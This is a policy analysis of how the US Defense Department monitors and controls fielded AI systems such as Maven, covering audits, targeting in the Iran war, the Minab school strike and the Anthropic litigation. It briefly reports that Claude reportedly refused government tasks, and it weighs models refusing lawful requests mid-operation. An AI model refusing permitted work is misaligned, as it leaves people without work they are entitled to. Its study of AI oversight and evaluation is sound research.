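According to Military Times, CDAO records showed that 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the department's Responsible AI plan were incomplete in April 2026, nearly four years into the plan. This count is a poor measure of how much monitoring work remains, because appointing an official and building a department-wide tool each count as one line.

Seven vacancies among the Responsible AI Division's ten posts help to explain the delay. The posts, which include one for an AI ethicist, date from a 2023 memorandum. The Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which CDAO officials attributed to other work, such as guidance on generative AI. The few people who could have organised the meetings were writing that guidance.

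Officials from four components said that during the gap they had run into problems that joint discussion could have eased. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their share of the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to get examples of good practice from other components while building its own oversight system. A council could have told the Air Force what the Navy had already tried, although it cannot detect drift in a fielded model.

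GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The department agreed to both by email but had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication. Its response to an earlier recommendation, that the CDAO set a timeline for identifying the department's AI workforce, is a better indication of its pace. The department partly agreed, and in August 2024 it promised to assign codes to AI jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish. A year later it had told GAO nothing further. GAO has suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on this recommendation and on the one about defining who is responsible for what.

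### What people mean by Maven

The survey covers ten projects thinly. Much more is public about Maven, though the name covers several things that need separate measurements.

Maven's detectors find objects in imagery and, according to GAO, direct analysts to unusual activity in near real time. They are part of a wider programme, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes from the Maven Smart System, the platform that combines the detectors' output with other feeds. The Joint Staff, the combatant commands and some NATO allies use the platform. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, and the department added Smart System work to the contract that autumn.

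An evaluator would have to measure the detectors, the platform's records and the language model's rankings separately, since a good score for one is no evidence about the other two.

### An old comparison with human analysts

In the best-known measurement of Maven, it correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. A Bloomberg report made these figures public on 29 February 2024. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the opening of that report, which describes a 2020 exercise by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps at Fort Liberty, North Carolina. An AI program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it. When they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

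This scene shows how the procedure was supposed to work, but one correctly identified tank is not evidence of how often the program was right. The percentages come from the corps's evaluations, in which analysts and software had to identify objects. Maven's training data at the time reportedly emphasised deserts, and its success rate fell elsewhere. Public accounts do not give the number of images, the mix of objects or the rate of false alarms. It is also unclear whether 60% was the share of real objects that Maven found or the share of its labels that were right. If it was the latter, the share of objects Maven missed is unknown.

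Maven is meant to assist analysts, so how well they perform with its help matters more than how well it performs alone. Suppose an analyst labels 84% of objects correctly and Maven 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 objects, both would be right about 50 times, only the analyst 34 times, only Maven 10 times and neither 6 times. An analyst who always knew which label to believe would get 94 right, while one who always deferred to Maven would get 60, far fewer than the 84 expected without it. Real mistakes are not independent, since netting that hides an object from the software may also hide it from the analyst. The published comparison does not show where between these extremes soldiers using Maven fell.

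The figure is a poor guide to Maven's accuracy today, which could be higher or lower. Developers have had more than two years since the test to improve the detectors, and the figure predates the use of Claude to rank targets. In August 2026 the essay in War on the Rocks still called it the most recent public test data, and said that nobody outside the programme could tell whether the gap had closed, widened or reversed. It also said that the department relied on vendors' benchmarks and could not measure the gap independently.

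The essay cites HalluLens, a civilian benchmark on which frontier language models invented answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Ranking targets from supplied intelligence is a different task, so these rates should not be applied to Maven. But the rates vary widely between models, which is a reason to test each replacement for Claude on the job it will do.

### Contracts that did not specify performance

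A buyer who wants to know whether a model is getting worse needs a contract that defines good performance and gives the buyer the data to check it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined how well federal agencies' contracts had done this. The auditors studied 13 purchases at four agencies and analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. They chose the four Pentagon cases, including Maven, from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. This sample, too, cannot be taken as representative of the whole department.

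Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's imagery work, told GAO that the department first funded the project without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. They later found that they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliveries. They said they were adding metrics and requirements for model performance before awarding follow-on contracts, so that they could judge whether vendors' deliveries met users' needs.

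The officials' admission is good evidence of a gap in supervision, because they had little to gain by making it. But it concerns only one means of supervision, the contractual accuracy target. Testers may still have measured a vendor's model when its contract set no target, and Maven's officials reported having test and evaluation staff on their teams. The officials also tried out several vendors' products under small contracts before committing to larger ones. Such a trial shows which model is best at the time of purchase, but a performance requirement in the follow-on contract can still apply after the enemy has changed its camouflage.

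The agency's officials also had trouble deciding how much data and intellectual property the government should own. They brought lawyers, programme staff and contracting staff together for a two-day meeting on the question, then wrote more specific terms, but said they still needed training on the clauses. If the contractor controls the labelled images, the government may be unable to give them to an independent evaluator for retesting, or to a competitor who offers a better model. The War on the Rocks essay claims that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because of data rights.

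Continuing evaluation was hard at all five agencies where GAO interviewed officials, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose staff said that well-defined universal tests for AI do not yet exist. Money is part of the problem. Officials at Project Linchpin, an Army effort to build shared AI infrastructure and provide testing, said that buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the cost of supporting it afterwards. Programmes that make this mistake will find it hard to pay for monitoring later.

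In a civilian case from the same study, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used a vendor's model to assess storm and other disaster damage from aerial images. Its officials found that the model struggled to distinguish types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not write down what they had said. The agency then kept the vendor for another twelve months. Without a written record, colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might never have learned of the weakness. The agency had retired the system by February 2026.

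None of the four agencies, the Pentagon included, required officials to record such lessons. The Pentagon agreed to change its policy.

The department's inspector general also examined the CDAO in the November 2024 evaluation that found its AI policy late. The evaluation covered governance and purchasing but did not measure the accuracy of any model. By publication, the inspector general had closed one of its two recommendations and listed the other as "resolved", meaning that management had agreed to a remedy or proposed one, but the inspectors had not yet verified it.

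### Counting targets in Operation Epic Fury

Maven had its largest publicly known combat test in the war with Iran. The air and missile campaign, which the US named Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said the Maven Smart System helped the Pentagon choose weapons as well as targets (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name a specific system. Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* observed that Central Command's published fact sheets also omit Maven, but refer to "special capabilities we can't list here!"

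The figures used to describe the campaign's speed measure different things. Central Command's count for the first ten days appears in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*, and the last three rows come from the War on the Rocks essay.

| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | First 24 hours | Targets struck |
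| More than 5,000 | First 10 days | Targets struck |
| 13,000 | 38 days | Strikes |
| 5,000 | A single day | The targeting pace that Project Maven says it has reached |
| 1,000 | One hour | A goal for "high-quality" targeting decisions |

US forces averaged about 340 strikes a day over the whole campaign. A system able to process 5,000 targets a day can handle nearly fifteen times that number, so most of what it processes need not end in a strike. It is also uncertain how many of the first day's targets came from Maven. The War on the Rocks essay credits Claude and Maven with generating and ranking roughly 1,000, about the number struck, while the Washington Post's sources spoke of "hundreds" of suggestions. Central Command already had plans and target lists for Iran, and some targets probably came from those.

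None of these figures shows how often the target was what planners believed it to be. To find that out, investigators would have to establish what stood at each location and compare it with the target record. If one strike in a hundred had hit a misidentified site, 13,000 strikes would include 130 such errors, and the figures in the table would be the same.

Whether a strike is lawful depends on what commanders knew or could have found out, what precautions they took, and whether they expected civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. A strike on a correctly identified headquarters can be unlawful if they expected it to kill too many civilians next door. Commanders can also act lawfully and still hit the wrong building after a reasonable check, with harm that depends on who was there.

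Faster decisions leave less time to check each one. A thousand decisions an hour is one every 3.6 seconds, so 100 people sharing the work would each have six minutes per target. That may be enough time to check a missile launcher photographed that morning, but not a building whose record is ten years old.

### What investigators found about the school in Minab

The strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Minab, on the first day of the war, is the case with the most public detail. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, but Bloomberg described the findings from interviews with officials involved, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays Bloomberg's account. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school, killing 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission put total deaths at 157.

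Bloomberg's sources described several failures that together led to the strike on the Minab school. Outdated intelligence listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although satellite images showed a playground there. An analyst had noticed some of the changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The order for an overwhelming opening assault then shortened the time for final checks, and the department had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians.

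The officials also said that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on AI, especially the Maven Smart System, because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and said there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Both accounts could be true. The software may have done what its designers intended while its users believed it was also doing something else. Testing the detector would not have revealed this, nor would testing the users with only up-to-date records. Evaluators could have looked for it by planting, say, 50 outdated records among 1,000 in an exercise and counting how many the staff caught with and without the software.

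A source told Bloomberg that after the attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers might have missed. These would be useful if they work, but they could also make the original problem worse, because users now have more reason to assume that the software is checking for them. Someone needs to measure how many outdated records the tools miss and tell the users.

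How much the software contributed is still unclear. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The available reporting does not show that AI chose the school by itself. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but a person who approves a target using the same faulty record is not checking that record independently.

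The UN mission examined the Minab strike and another in Lamerd that killed 22 people. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Its report does not bind any court, and because the finding concerns the conduct of the United States, it does not establish whether a model malfunctioned.

### Missing measurements and secret ones

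In a few cases, the public evidence supports the conclusion that nobody monitors these systems, but in others the lack of published results shows only that the department keeps information secret.

| Public evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Maven's early contracts lacked performance requirements | One means of supervision was missing |
| The Marine Corps lacked Responsible AI tools on classified systems | Those tools were missing there, though it may have had others |
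| Three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems | Nobody had settled the matter, or nobody had told them |
| The accuracy figure in public use dates from 2024 | Either explanation |
| The department has not released the Minab inquiry | Investigators have findings that the public cannot read |
| GAO chose its Pentagon cases from a classified list | The department keeps records that outsiders cannot see |

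A lack of published results is, on its own, very weak evidence that a military programme does not monitor its model, because militaries have good reasons to hide both good and bad results. An enemy who learned that a detector misses vehicles under a certain kind of netting would use that netting to hide its vehicles. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a programme monitors its model, and that a programme with monitoring would publish a result one time in twenty. Seeing nothing published should then lower the outsider's estimate only to about 49%.

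Secrecy does harm even where monitoring is good. When the department took down the Operational Test Director's annual reports, for example, outsiders lost access to information that officials had already judged safe to publish. The department could also disclose a good deal about Maven without helping an enemy, such as how often evaluators retest the detectors, whether they work for the programme office, and when a poor result last led someone to restrict a model's use. Cleared auditors mainly need permission to read the accuracy measurements if these already exist; otherwise, someone has to collect and label the images first.

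## What a standing evaluation body would do

No Pentagon office is responsible for collecting and labelling those images for every fielded system. Since 2020, several advisory groups have proposed a permanent body or official to do at least part of this work. Their main recommendations did not expressly give that body the power to take a failing model away from a unit that wanted to keep it.

### Proposals from 2020 to 2026

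In October 2020 the consultancy WestExec Advisors published *Building Trust Through Testing*, by Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Gabrielle Chefitz. Open Philanthropy's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems* records that the funder recommended a $540,000 contract for the work. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that hosted the launch, the report called for research with industry and universities, a risk-based framework for testing machine learning, and a body in the Office of the Secretary of Defense to coordinate testing. A coordinating body can get test organisations to share methods, but it normally cannot overrule them.

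The department adopted the idea of a framework more fully than that of a coordinating body. According to the CDAO's 2024 slides, its assurance staff are tasked with writing best practices, building test tools and assessing programmes. The best practices are meant to get testers with no AI background 80% to 90% of the way to a solution. Two separate officials remained responsible for developmental and operational testing.

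The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, reported in March 2021. Its *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* would spread the work across the government. The Pentagon would test systems continuously, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology would supply metrics and tools. Each armed service and national security agency would appoint a full-time senior lead for Responsible AI, because people doing that work outside the Pentagon were mostly part-time volunteers. A standing group of experts would advise them. The commission also wanted audits, a review mechanism for the riskiest systems, and more federal research money for testing.

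*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) sets out the practices behind these recommendations. It defines "fielding" to include monitoring and sustainment, so responsibility for a model would continue after a unit received it. The Pentagon appointed Responsible AI leads under its 2022 plan, but a lead can train staff and advise buyers without measuring anything.

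The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that nobody in the Department of the Air Force below the Secretary and the chiefs of the Air Force and Space Force could change how the whole department tested AI. The commander of the 96th Operations Group had also been the department's chief of AI test and operations since 2022, but lacked the authority to make the changes the National Academies committee thought necessary. The committee recommended a general or senior civilian who would report to the Secretary and have the necessary staff, money, and powers delegated by the Secretary and the two chiefs.

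The committee had in mind a precedent from 2015, when the Air Force's chief of staff put General Ellen Pawlikowski in charge of experimentation during a study of the subject. The group she set up received its charter before the study ended and was still at work in 2023. The Air Force can evidently create such a post quickly when its leaders want one. But a group that promotes experiments has an easier job than an official who must tell a commander that a fielded system is failing. It is unclear whether the Air Force ever created the testing post.

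Congress ordered a broader study in the defence act for 2022. The resulting Defense Science Board *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) observes that people learn a great deal about a system's performance after formal testing ends. It recommends continuous testing that extends into training and operations, and continuous assessment of what adversaries can do. Congress had also asked the board to consider a single office for overseeing tests, but the board recommended refining the roles of existing offices. The board can only advise, and by December 2025 the department had not put its own version of continuous testing into policy.

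The 2026 proposals are mostly for resources. In October, GAO recommended a charter for the Responsible AI Working Council and action on staffing. The August essay in War on the Rocks proposes that the department own its test methods and equipment. It also notes that President Trump's June memorandum ordered a reserve corps of outside technical experts, which could ease the shortage of evaluators if Congress funds it. Congress has come closest to creating an evaluation body with its temporary assessment team, which is due to end by 2030.

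### Eight functions and who performs them

A body that supervised fielded models would need to perform eight functions. Existing offices already cover parts of most of them.

| Function | Who does part of it now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a register of systems and versions | CDAO, which counts uses of AI | Versions, and uses that nobody has reported |
| Set retest triggers | Programme offices | A common minimum |
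| Obtain operational data | CDAO, which can order data released | A duty to use that power for monitoring |
| Run independent tests | Operational Test Director and the services' test agencies | Cheap or fast-changing systems |
| Collect incident reports | No department-wide office publicly identified | A shared channel, which a House draft would create |
| Share findings across services | Responsible AI Working Council | A charter and regular meetings |
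| Order limits or withdrawal | Commanders | An independent person who can start the process |
| Report to Congress | Operational Test Director | Regular results for fielded models |

Most of the other functions depend on the register. If developers updated all 378 known uses of AI every month, the register would need more than 4,500 new entries a year, so software would have to create most entries when units installed the models. Vendors kept similar records under the Rating Maintenance Phase, but they did not have to record where each customer used the product.

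A list of every model, version and known weakness would attract spies. NSCAI warned that monitoring can open new routes for espionage and tampering. The body could store the list of weaknesses separately from the record of where each model is used, but its own staff would then find it harder to match the two.

Incident reporting needs a low threshold. One false alert that an analyst rejects means little, but forty similar alerts from different units may reveal a fault before anyone acts on a false one.

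### An updated detector in three theatres

In a hypothetical case, drones in three theatres use the same vehicle detector and all receive a new version on the same day. The body would ask each theatre for a random sample of 200 alerts from the month before the update and 200 from the month after.

| Theatre | False alerts before, of 200 | False alerts after, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Northern forest | 22 | 21 |
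| Coast | 18 | 19 |
| Desert | 20 | 48 |
| All three | 60 of 600 (10%) | 88 of 600 (15%) |

In the desert, the share of false alerts has risen by 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. Units in the forest and on the coast would honestly report that the new version works. An office that watched only the combined share of false alerts might see nothing alarming, especially if its limit was 20%.

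The body checks its register and finds the same version, camera and confidence threshold in all three theatres, which makes a faulty installation less likely. Something other than the update could still be the cause, such as fewer real targets in the desert this month or civilians there using different vehicles. To find out, evaluators run both versions of the detector on drone recordings of 2,000 civilian objects in the desert, 1,000 recorded before the update and 1,000 after it.

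| Civilian objects wrongly flagged | Recorded before the update | Recorded after the update |
|---|---|---|
| By the old version | 20 of 1,000 | 21 of 1,000 |
| By the new version | 59 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 |

Each version does about equally well on both sets of images, so the desert has not changed in a way that affects accuracy. The new version makes about three times as many mistakes as the old one on either set, so the update caused the increase. If the old version had also flagged 60 of the later objects, evaluators would have looked for a change in the desert instead.

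Analysts then review the extra mistakes and find that most involve water trailers parked under shade cloth. These are common in the desert and rare in the other theatres, and the developer's test set contained none. The body warns units about to move to the desert, tells the other services that use the model, and adds shaded trailers to the tests for later versions. The forest and coastal units can keep the update.

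At a minute per image, labelling the 1,200 alerts and confirming the 2,000 civilian objects would take one analyst about 53 hours. That is manageable for one detector, but it would be a heavy workload if the body investigated every small rise in every theatre.

### A central office or the services' own testers

The desert command's testers could have run the same comparison if they had kept the old version. They know the local vehicles and would probably have recognised a shaded water trailer sooner than staff in Washington. But they lacked knowledge of other theatres, including which units were about to encounter the same trailers.

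Six of the ten components in GAO's survey said that sharing resources and good practice would help them apply the Responsible AI tenets, according to Military Times. Representative Don Bacon told a hearing in May 2025 that the department often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what." Both suggest demand for more central help, but neither is evidence that a central office would run better tests. Relying on a central office is also risky because it could become inactive for a long time, as the Responsible AI Working Council did.

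The National Academies placed their proposed official inside the Department of the Air Force, close to its test centres and operating units. That official would have had no authority over a Navy unit using the same model. A sensible division of work would have a central office keep the register, set the minimum retest triggers and collect incident reports, while the services run routine tests. The central office would also need a few testers of its own for when theatres disagree, or when a service keeps approving a model that its own units complain about.

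### Testers who need the developer's help

The National Academies say that testing AI requires "radically deeper continuous technical integration" among designers, testers and users. Under the Department of Defense guidebook, test results should influence both the design of a system and the plan for using it, so that developers avoid expensive rework. In the desert case, the developer might know that the latest training images included many military vehicles under cloth. Evaluators who did not work closely with the developer would take longer to find that out.

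The objection is that people who test a colleague's model may go easy on it, the same conflict of roles that the JAIC had. Relying on suppliers' benchmarks creates a similar problem. The National Academies also wanted the testing official they proposed to be separate from the Air Force's chief data and AI officer, though their stated reason was the expertise that testing requires.

Evaluators can work beside developers every day without giving them the held-back test images or control over evaluators' careers. The evaluators would have to replace some of those images regularly, so independence requires time to label new images as well as money for salaries.

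### How much outsiders can see

Publishing the desert result would show an enemy what the detector confuses with a military vehicle, and perhaps suggest a cheap decoy. But if nobody outside the programme could see the result, Congress could not find out whether anybody had fixed the fault. NSCAI argued that Congress and the public need to see that the government can catch critical flaws in time.

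*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* proposes publishing general information about how a state tests its weapons while withholding technical details. The United States already handles legal reviews of weapons this way, disclosing the process but not the review of a particular weapon. The paper also suggests letting outside parties observe a system in operation.

The paper's argument for openness concerns other states as well as voters. If a government fears that a rival is rushing AI weapons into service, it may cut its own tests short to keep up. Evidence that the rival tests carefully could reduce that fear. The paper draws on Cold War agreements to exchange military information. These are an imperfect guide because each side could count the other's missiles, but a state cannot see how well a rival's model has been tested. The paper also acknowledges that sharing safety information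 could help an adversary build better weapons.

Users need to know immediately about the desert fault involving shaded trailers. Cleared congressional staff could read the error rates, and the public could learn how many updates the body tested and restricted that year. An office could make the public numbers look better by choosing easy tests, so someone with clearance would have to check the underlying records.

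### The supplier as a monitor

A model's supplier may notice faults that no single customer could. It knows how it trained the model, and its civilian customers may run into the same faults. It can also repair the model. But it has a commercial reason to play down bad news, and on a classified network it may see only what the government chooses to pass on.

A supplier that bans a use by contract still needs a way to find out whether anyone is breaking the ban. Suppose a contract forbids using a language model to choose targets without a person involved, and the model runs on a network with no outside connection. The supplier could train the model to refuse such requests, but would learn about them only if the customer shared its logs or let the supplier's cleared staff work on site. Even with logs, the supplier might not know what happened after the model answered.

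The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about limits on use, which public discussion has often confused with technical control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarises the two positions. Anthropic said that Claude could not yet safely run lethal weapons without human control or carry out mass surveillance of Americans, and insisted that the government promise not to use it for either. The Pentagon said that it, not a private company, must decide which functions its AI tools can perform safely.

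The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides were arguing largely about who would set the limit.

By November, Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, had told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, and that a company with such terms was a risk to the department's supply chain (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Court documents and legal accounts describe two prohibited uses, both narrower than those Michael listed.

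### Two court rulings on Anthropic

The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts reached different results. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under the first law, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

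On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that building restrictions into Claude through training counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. The majority also found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive or subversive conduct and did not cover a supplier that openly enforced its terms.

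Anthropic said it remained "confident in our position", and on 13 October it asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it reversed rulings for the executive in three earlier cases. No decision had been reported by the start of December, so the ban stands under the second law.

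Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that during the litigation, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its model for government customers, Claude Gov, after deployment. The court's majority relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to push updates. It also cited cases in which Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, though Anthropic had later resolved them.

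This reasoning could discourage suppliers from monitoring their models. A supplier that can send updates can more easily repair a fault, but National Law Review warns that this ability could now make the supplier a supply chain risk. Seventeen former officials, including Haines of the WestExec report, told the court in October that the ruling could also deter companies from building safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The department has a serious reply, which is that troops may suffer if a model refuses a lawful request in the middle of an operation, however good the supplier's motives were.

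An independent evaluator could settle part of this dispute by measuring how often Claude and its competitors refuse legitimate military requests, and how often they make dangerous mistakes when they comply. Anthropic's claim that Claude is not ready for autonomous weapons is partly a claim about performance, so test results could support or weaken it. Testing cannot show whether a company or an elected government should set the policy. The War on the Rocks essay identifies problems with leaving that choice to companies, but argues that the department's weak testing undermines its claim to be the sole judge.

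A standing body could also let developers help fix fielded models without giving them access to classified networks. In the desert case, it could photograph water trailers under shade cloth at home and send the developer those pictures instead of the classified ones. The developer would fix the model, evaluators would test the new version, and government staff would install it.

### Stopping a model in the middle of a war

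Advisory findings are as easy to ignore as the Responsible AI tenets, which are not binding. An evaluation body that can only advise could find the desert fault in a week and then wait months for someone to act.

The argument against letting the body stop a model's use is that its evaluators may not know how much harm losing the model would do in battle. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends comparing a weapon with the available alternatives, including people. For the desert detector, the comparison might look like this, assuming that analysts accept every correct alert and one false alert in twenty. The figures for searching by eye are also invented.

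| Choice in the desert | Military vehicles found, of 200 | Civilian objects reported as military, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the new version | 190 | 3 |
| Restore the old version | 180 | 1 |
| Withdraw the detector and search by eye | 120 | 2 |

Complete withdrawal is the worst choice here, because the old version finds more vehicles and leads to fewer mistakes than analysts working by eye. Choosing between the two versions is harder. Restoring the old one means missing ten more military vehicles, some of which may be about to fire, but it prevents two false reports that could lead to strikes on civilians. Evaluators can supply these numbers, but they are not specially qualified to decide which harm is worse.

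Claude is a real example of a model being withdrawn during combat, although the reason was a contract dispute and not a failed test. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, and allowed a six-month phase-out. The department's Chief Information Officer later ordered their removal within 180 days. Forces still used Claude in the war. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the department was close to moving all its classified work off Anthropic's products, more than six months after the President's order.

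The risk may have been less urgent than the department claimed, or nobody may have been able to replace the model faster without hurting operations. Both could be true, and either should make an evaluation body cautious about ordering immediate withdrawal from every user.

The D.C. Circuit accepted the department's preference for a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of each use of Claude. An up-to-date register would make such a review cheaper. The department could then withdraw a model first from the tasks where it was most dangerous and keep using it longer for the others.

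Courts are also reluctant to interfere. In an earlier order in the Anthropic case, the D.C. Circuit weighed the financial harm to one company against the difficulty of judges managing the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Commanders could make a similar argument against an evaluator's order, and it would be stronger if the model was helping to protect troops at the time.

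Giving the body the power to restrict a model temporarily would answer much of this objection. The body could order the desert units back to the old version for 14 days, and a senior officer could overrule it by signing an explanation that also went to Congress. That officer should not be the operational commander, because the commander sees the missed launchers at once but may learn about the civilian trailers much later, if at all. In an emergency, the commander could keep using the new version for a day or two while waiting for a decision.

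Units would also have to be able to carry out the order. If the desert drones had deleted the old version to save space, units could only use the faulty detector or search by eye. A body with the power to restrict models would therefore need to check before each update that units had kept the previous version and knew how to restore it.
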